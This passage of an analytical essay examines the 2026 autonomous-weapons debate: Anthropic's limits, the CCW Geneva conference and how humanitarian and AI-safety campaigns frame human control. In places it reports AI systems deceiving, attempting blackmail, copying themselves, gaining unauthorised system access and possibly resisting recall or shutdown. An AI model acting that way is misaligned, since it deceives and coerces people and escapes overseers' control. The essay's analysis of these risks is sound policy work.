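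Even if perfectly enforced, Anthropic's red line would not have settled concerns about target-listing systems like Lavender and Gospel, which fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that he was worried about these systems. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," he said. He accepts that a person who approves the list provides the supervision campaigners ask for, but thinks it is a separate question how carefully anyone checks the targets.

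Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and operational planning, which Amodei listed among the uses he was proud of. Claude was part of Maven when American missiles hit the school at Minab on the morning after the deadline. Amodei also called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but it may not be fully autonomous by Amodei's, because an operator can still stop it. A Pentagon official complained to Axios that Anthropic's limits had a "considerable gray area" and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Asaro's generous explanation was that nobody can define surveillance clearly in the age of AI. His other explanation was that the Pentagon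 wanted the forbidden uses and preferred not to say so.

### Whether anyone argued from loss of control

Neither side argued that an autonomous weapon might escape human control in the AI safety sense. In his emails to Michael, Amodei worried that such weapons would make mistakes, not that they would disobey. In an essay published in January, he had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is closer to the danger of machines obeying the wrong people. Tegmark demanded "meaningful human control" of all AI systems but did not mention systems that resist it. Judge Lin noted that language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that the risk is greater when they act autonomously. She said this to explain Anthropic's safeguards, and her ruling did not depend on it.

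The argument came instead from Paul Scharre, an outside analyst who had dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction. In his essay on the dispute, published in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he asks, "How will humans retain control of AI-driven warfare fought at machine speed?" He expects drone swarms to push armed forces into handing more and more tasks to machines, until people can't supervise them and have to trust them.

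Scharre then describes a "stranger and more insidious" threat, that an AI system "might secretly work against its user or developer to pursue its own goals", which he calls "a new kind of insider threat" for armed forces. He admits that this sounds like science fiction, but says that in tests AI systems have lied, attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves. He also cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of what happens when people lose control of much simpler automation.

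Scharre's short essay makes most of the continuum argument, but he doesn't call for a ban. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and test it better. He thinks armed forces need rules because they want weapons that work as intended, "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical". Humanitarian campaigners may hope that fear of uncontrollable AI will bring them allies, but those allies can include people who want more reliable autonomous weapons.

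Still, loss of control gives a reason for refusal that differs from both Amodei's and the objection of principle. The checkpoint machine that errs once in 5,000 cars might also keep firing after being ordered to stop, and its error rate would not reveal this. Better aim doesn't answer that objection, and greater capability may make it more serious. A trustworthy way to check that the machine will obey would answer it, and someone may eventually find one. Until then, the objection would remain even if better aim had answered Amodei's. His own company, Anthropic, has since supplied evidence for it, reporting in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

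The Pentagon also feared losing control, but to a supplier rather than to AI. The appeals court accepted that a model that might refuse an order in battle could be a risk, even if nobody at Anthropic could interfere with it. A model that never refused would remove that risk, but it would also obey illegal orders, which is one side of Aguirre's dilemma.

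## Joint campaigning and the Geneva review conference of November 2026

Max Tegmark asked for legislation in February because one company's refusal does not bind anyone else. A treaty could bind the armies themselves. Governments could have started negotiating one at the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, but it ended before dawn on the 21st with an agreement to keep working for two more years. Humanitarian campaigners and the Future of Life Institute had both lobbied for a binding treaty, so the conference is a good place to look for signs that joint campaigning replaces one movement's aims with the other's.

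### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Delegates had a draft from the CCW's expert group, which had spent three years on the "elements" of an instrument and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its chair's presentation. The group did not settle whether the instrument would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

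The consensus was thin, though. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" Turkey accepted the report but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

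The most detailed account of the week comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his adjectives need some discounting, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
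2. By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
4. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same instrument without the presumption.
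5. At about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

So the majority had given up a guaranteed binding treaty before the final argument over the verb. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. If that is true, no argument about dignity, civilians or loss of control over AI could have changed the Russian vote that night.

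The verb "elaborate" probably does not by itself rule out a binding treaty. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime, a committee Russia had proposed, also had a mandate to "elaborate" it. But that mandate named a convention, so the result was clearly meant to be binding, whereas the Geneva mandate names only "an instrument".

Over the next two years the expert group will develop that instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing law and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament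 chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Any of the convention's 128 parties can still block such a treaty.

Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow the convention's existing rules, at a time of rising civilian casualties. Those rules cover mines and incendiary weapons, which humanitarian campaigners have worked on for much longer than on autonomous weapons.

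### Who resisted

Reports agree on Russia's position but differ on that of nearly every other country. *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, put the number of supporters at 98 halfway through the conference.

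Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, gives a longer list of opponents. It names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that develop AI weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO countries, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. These statements are hard to reconcile, because four of the six named opponents belong to NATO and a CCW protocol binds the states that join it. Perhaps most European governments favoured a protocol but the larger arms producers did not. Some governments may also have preferred a non-binding text but been willing to accept a protocol if everyone else did.

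Accounts of the American role differ too. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Løvold says both countries gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted. Both accounts may be right, since a government that dislikes a treaty has little to lose by being polite when another is certain to block it.

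The list of opponents gives some support to the competition claim, because the states with the most to gain from AI weapons were the least willing to accept binding limits. Supporters of a treaty also wanted reassurance. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a forum in September that the rules must assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests". But rivalry is not the whole explanation, because some governments argued that the existing law of war is enough, which a state could believe without any rival in mind.

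### Taking the treaty elsewhere

Many campaigners now want to leave the CCW. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark calls the agreement "empty" and asks frustrated states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard". According to Antena 3, the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years (a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives after a war), and states have gone outside it before, to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

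The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by vote. In resolution 80/57, from the session that began in September 2025, it still left the matter with the CCW, asking the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross. That is far more than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules in Geneva. Some of the extra states presumably supported the call because the word "instrument" commits them to little, so support would probably shrink in a vote on a treaty.

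A treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel could still be worth having on humanitarian grounds. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions also lack several of the largest military powers, and campaigners value them for the stigma they attach to the weapons and for the stockpiles members have destroyed.

Their absence weakens the precedent claim much more, because that claim depends on hostile great powers getting practice in restraint. A treaty among countries that mostly do not build advanced AI would give that practice to the wrong governments. Someone who cared only about the precedent might prefer to stay in the CCW, where the United States, Russia and China at least take part. Tegmark's wish to leave suggests that he now wants the treaty mainly for its own sake, or that he no longer expects the CCW to provide that practice.

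After the conference, the evidence for the precedent claim is poor. By Tegmark's count, states are in their 14th year of talks, and they have most recently seen how much one delegation can delay. A more useful precedent may come from the United States and China. American officials said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that same week. Even a vague understanding between those two governments would do more for later rules on advanced AI than a detailed treaty that neither had signed, though it would do much less for people within range of Russian drones.

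### One demand, several reasons

The main groups make similar demands. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, which is nearly what the Red Cross proposes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has long called such weapons morally repugnant and asked states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

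The timetables differ slightly. Mother Jones reports that the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the same in a joint release that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before the conference.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke in that release of "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems", where "existential" seems to mean "very grave". The reasons given in the release are unlawful killing, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. An Amnesty official also warns of "devastating consequences for humanity", but the release mentions no system that resists its operators and no threat to humanity's survival.

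Journalists use "existential" just as loosely. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) describes Pope Leo XIV and many campaigners as framing the issue as "an existential debate" because AI weapons might become too common to regulate. That argument is about timing, and one could also make it about landmines.

The Catholic Church has come closer to a real continuum argument than any of the secular humanitarian groups. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican issued in January 2025 under Leo's predecessor, Francis, condemns autonomous weapons because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It then suggests that machines able to kill precisely are only a small step from machines able to destroy on a large scale, and for that reason treats some researchers' fear of an existential risk as deserving serious attention. Because that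 step is an increase in destructive power, the argument is closer to Aguirre's worry about mass killing than to the fear that people might be unable to stop a machine. The note's main objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on the prospect of superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute has moved toward humanitarian arguments. In a statement after the conference, Tegmark expressed alarm that the weapons "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". His colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or make them. The UN human rights office had also warned about armed groups and criminals before the conference. Neither Tegmark nor Hehir argued that the weapons are an early stage of losing control over AI.

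The institute also said a good deal about advanced AI in this period, but in separate publications. On 18 November, in the middle of the conference, it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. On 28 September it had published a report on a New York forum about the treaty and, separately, a response to a call by heads of state for control of the most advanced models. Publishing these separately on the same day suggests that the institute was not trying to merge the two campaigns.

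The two meanings of human control begin to blur only in the report on that forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) says that rules are necessary to prevent "the situation (and these systems) from escaping meaningful human control". The Red Cross, which cosponsored the forum, uses the term for something a commander can neglect but a weapon cannot escape. The speakers quoted in the report, including ministers from Austria and Nigeria, kept to this older meaning.

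The same report cites "accidental school strikes" as a reason for urgency. If this refers to Minab, it makes two mistakes that should concern humanitarian campaigners. The treaty that the forum called for would not have covered Maven, and a UN mission had just found that American forces acted recklessly there, which is worse than an accident. The critics' complaint about blame applies to this sentence. It also applies, to a lesser extent, to Stop Killer Robots, whose director, Nicole van Rooijen, described autonomous weapons technology as "including AI in the targeting cycle", which stretches the term to include software that the campaign's proposed ban would not cover.

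### A continuum of a different kind

Stop Killer Robots has its own continuum argument, based on the idea of digital dehumanisation. The campaign objects to software that sorts people by race or gender in policing, at borders and in public services, and it treats autonomous weapons as the far end of a range of automated decisions about people. On this view, the wrong begins when a machine treats a person as a pattern, whether a program stops someone's welfare payment after classing them as a likely fraudster or a drone kills someone after classing them as a likely fighter.

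This continuum runs from weapons towards everyday software, whereas the one in the extinction warnings runs from weapons towards superintelligence. A campaign that succeeds on weapons should therefore turn next to police use of facial recognition if the problem is dehumanisation, or to the companies training the most capable models if the problem is loss of control.

The two kinds of argument are compatible, and Jones's 2020 moral argument about software that makes decisions in courts and hospitals belongs to the first kind, even though it came from the Future of Life Institute. But the two kinds lead to different rankings of dangers. A perfectly obedient and accurate machine for shooting a particular class of people is about the worst thing on the campaign's scale, but it scores zero on a scale that measures only disobedience.

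The two scales probably overlap most where officers can still refuse a target but have stopped making real decisions, as in some of the safety scenarios. By the campaign's reasoning, this already wrongs the people targeted. In the scenarios, it matters because of what a misaligned system could later do with that decision-making authority.

### Why reasons shape treaties

Stuart Russell's 2022 account of his years in this debate suggests that campaigners' different reasons matter even when they all ask for the same treaty. He thought that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting, the danger that weapons would hit civilians because they could not tell them from soldiers. Like Amodei's argument about reliability, this objection weakens as the software improves, and governments can answer it by saying that they will build better software.

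Russell cared more about mass killing, so a group he belonged to considered a narrower ban, covering only small weapons that attack people. Suppose a treaty forbids autonomous weapons that target people and weigh less than five kilograms. Nobody could then legally fill a lorry with thousands of them. An autonomous armoured vehicle that picks out and shoots soldiers would remain legal, because it is expensive and nobody can hide 10,000 of them in a shipping container.

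But Russell saw that such a treaty would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, as long as the machines are large. For Stop Killer Robots it would be worse than incomplete, because states would have endorsed the principle that the campaign exists to oppose. A major power might well prefer this version, since it would give up weapons that mostly help terrorists and keep those it wants. The two movements could have split over such a deal, with the safety side calling it a success and the humanitarian side calling it a betrayal.

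Different reasons would produce different rules in other cases as well:

| Main reason for a treaty | The rule it suggests | What the rule would leave legal |
|---|---|---|
| Machines hit the wrong people | A test of accuracy before use | Any weapon that passes |
| A few people could kill a crowd | A ban on small, cheap weapons that target people | Large weapons that target people |
| No machine should decide to kill a person | A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people | Weapons that attack machines and buildings |
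| Machines could escalate a war in seconds | Limits on automatic replies to an attack | Slow weapons, including those that target people |
| A system might refuse to stop | A reliable way to stop it, and proof that it obeys | Obedient weapons of every kind |

The humanitarian groups and the Red Cross took the third rule to Geneva. The publicised demands did not include the fifth rule or the size limit that Russell's group discussed. Tegmark's statement proposes no rules of its own and supports the binding instrument that most states want. The safety movement's campaigners therefore appear to have adopted the humanitarian movement's position on the treaty's content more than the other way round.

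That could change in the next two years. The expert group must now draft something Russia can accept, and a ban limited to weapons that terrorists might use would be a natural compromise. Humanitarian campaigners would be wise to ask their allies in advance whether they would support such a ban.

### Loss of control in the drafts

The drafts contain little that an AI safety researcher would recognise as loss of control. The closest issue is predictability. Before the expert group's March session, some participants complained that the text had dropped previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that are unpredictable or do not allow meaningful human control.

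Suppose a commander tells a drone to hunt tanks in one valley until noon. If its software can extend the attack on its own into the next valley or the afternoon, the commander has lost control of the attack in the Red Cross's sense. This is also a mild version of what the safety researchers fear, because the machine has replaced a person's limits with its own.

A prohibition on unpredictable systems would cover a drone that strays into the next valley. But it wouldn't distinguish a drone with erratic software from one that has learned to ignore a recall order. The second needs a different test, because a system can disobey predictably.

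The draft definition may reach further than its drafters intended. In the December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". An AI agent that only has access to a computer is outside this definition, as is a model that advises a president. But if an air force connected an agent to its missile launchers and let it fire unaided, the agent would arguably become one of the technological components. The pathway claim concerns this kind of connection. A treaty with this definition could therefore restrict one of the more dangerous ways of giving an AI system military power, even if no delegate was thinking about superintelligence.

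A ban on weapons that target people would cover only part of the loss-of-control problem, because an agent firing at airfields would fall under the looser rules. These rules are still hypothetical, since the mandate agreed on 21 November contains no definition and doesn't mention prohibitions. The mandate leaves out loss of control, but it also leaves out the law of war's protections for civilians and any reference to human dignity. The humanitarian arguments have fared better in the expert group's report, though Turkey's reservation shows how differently states can read the words "human control" there.

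### A shared list of red lines

Some campaigners have tried to join the two agendas by putting them on one list. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, former heads of state and many organisations launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit. Its suggested examples include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI command of nuclear weapons, and mass surveillance, as well as systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot immediately switch off.

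Two movements can combine their demands in a list without any signatory having to believe that one item leads to another. A disarmament lawyer can think self-copying software is a fantasy and still want the item on weapons, which uses the campaigners' own standard of meaningful human control. This is more respectful and requires much less agreement than telling the lawyer that drones matter because they come before superintelligence.

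The drawback of a list is that governments can accept some items and reject others. A state that wants credit for acting on AI could accept the item against self-copying software, which no army currently wants, and reject the one on weapons. This risk is greater for the humanitarian campaigners, because their item is the one with powerful opponents. Safety campaigners can reduce the risk by refusing to call an agreement a success if it leaves out weapons. By late November 2026, the result on weapons was a promise to keep working until 2028, two years after the list's deadline.

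### Whether one danger crowds out another

Critics of the extinction warnings fear that the warnings draw attention away from people being killed in present wars. The best evidence on this concerns the public. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments in *PNAS* with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. All of them then said how worried they were about various risks.

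The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but left concern about present harms unchanged. If attention were fixed, concern about present harms should have fallen. Participants were considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so the unchanged concern about present harms is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction complaint.

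It is weaker evidence about the humanitarian form. Participants read a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and their answers, given straight afterwards, may not last. They were not choosing between a treaty on weapons and a treaty on advanced AI. Discrimination and misinformation also affect the participants' own societies, whereas people in Gaza or Sudan are far away, and concern for distant strangers might be easier to displace. The experiments do not settle whether it is.

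Alarming language might also hurt the campaign, even if it distracts no one. Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek, who study international security, asked why Stop Killer Robots had not won a ban after about ten years, and they partly blamed how it framed the issue. Campaigns against landmines could show what the weapons did to people. Autonomous weapons were complicated and had no known victims at the time, so campaigners presented them as an enormous threat instead. Solovyeva and Hynek think this exaggeration did not persuade people as the evidence against landmines had.

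If they are right, adding extinction to the case would make the problem worse. But their explanation looks weaker now. Three people, identified by name and age, died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the campaigners' November releases were mostly about weapons already in use, and the ICRC's August paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says such weapons are "already a reality". The framing had become much more concrete, and Russia blocked the talks anyway. At most, the framing affects how many states join the majority, which was already large.

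The distraction complaint can also be made against the campaign. According to Mother Jones, a UN report found that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover semi-autonomous or remotely piloted drones. A campaigner who accuses people who warn about extinction of neglecting today's victims should expect someone from Sudan to ask why the treaty is about autonomy. The reasonable answer is that preventing a new kind of harm is worthwhile even while an old one continues, which is roughly what the people who warn about extinction say too.

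Surveys of the public cannot show what happens to diplomats and donors, who have to divide limited time and money. A person can become more worried about two dangers at once, but an official with 200 working days a year cannot spend 150 on each. If a small foreign ministry has one expert on AI, a new round of talks on advanced models will probably take that person away from Geneva some of the time. A foundation that gives away $10 million a year and starts funding work on superintelligence must cut something else, unless the new subject brings in new money.

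Joint campaigning might bring in new money and influence. At the New York forum, the Future of Life Institute's name appeared beside those of the Red Cross and six governments, and the institute's wealthy and technical supporters may have reached officials whom Amnesty could not. To find out whether the humanitarian side has gained or lost, a study would have to compare its member organisations' budgets, the time officials gave them and the topics on diplomatic agendas before and after the extinction warnings became prominent in 2023. It would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of other changes in those years, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which probably did more than any campaign to bring autonomous weapons to ministers' attention.
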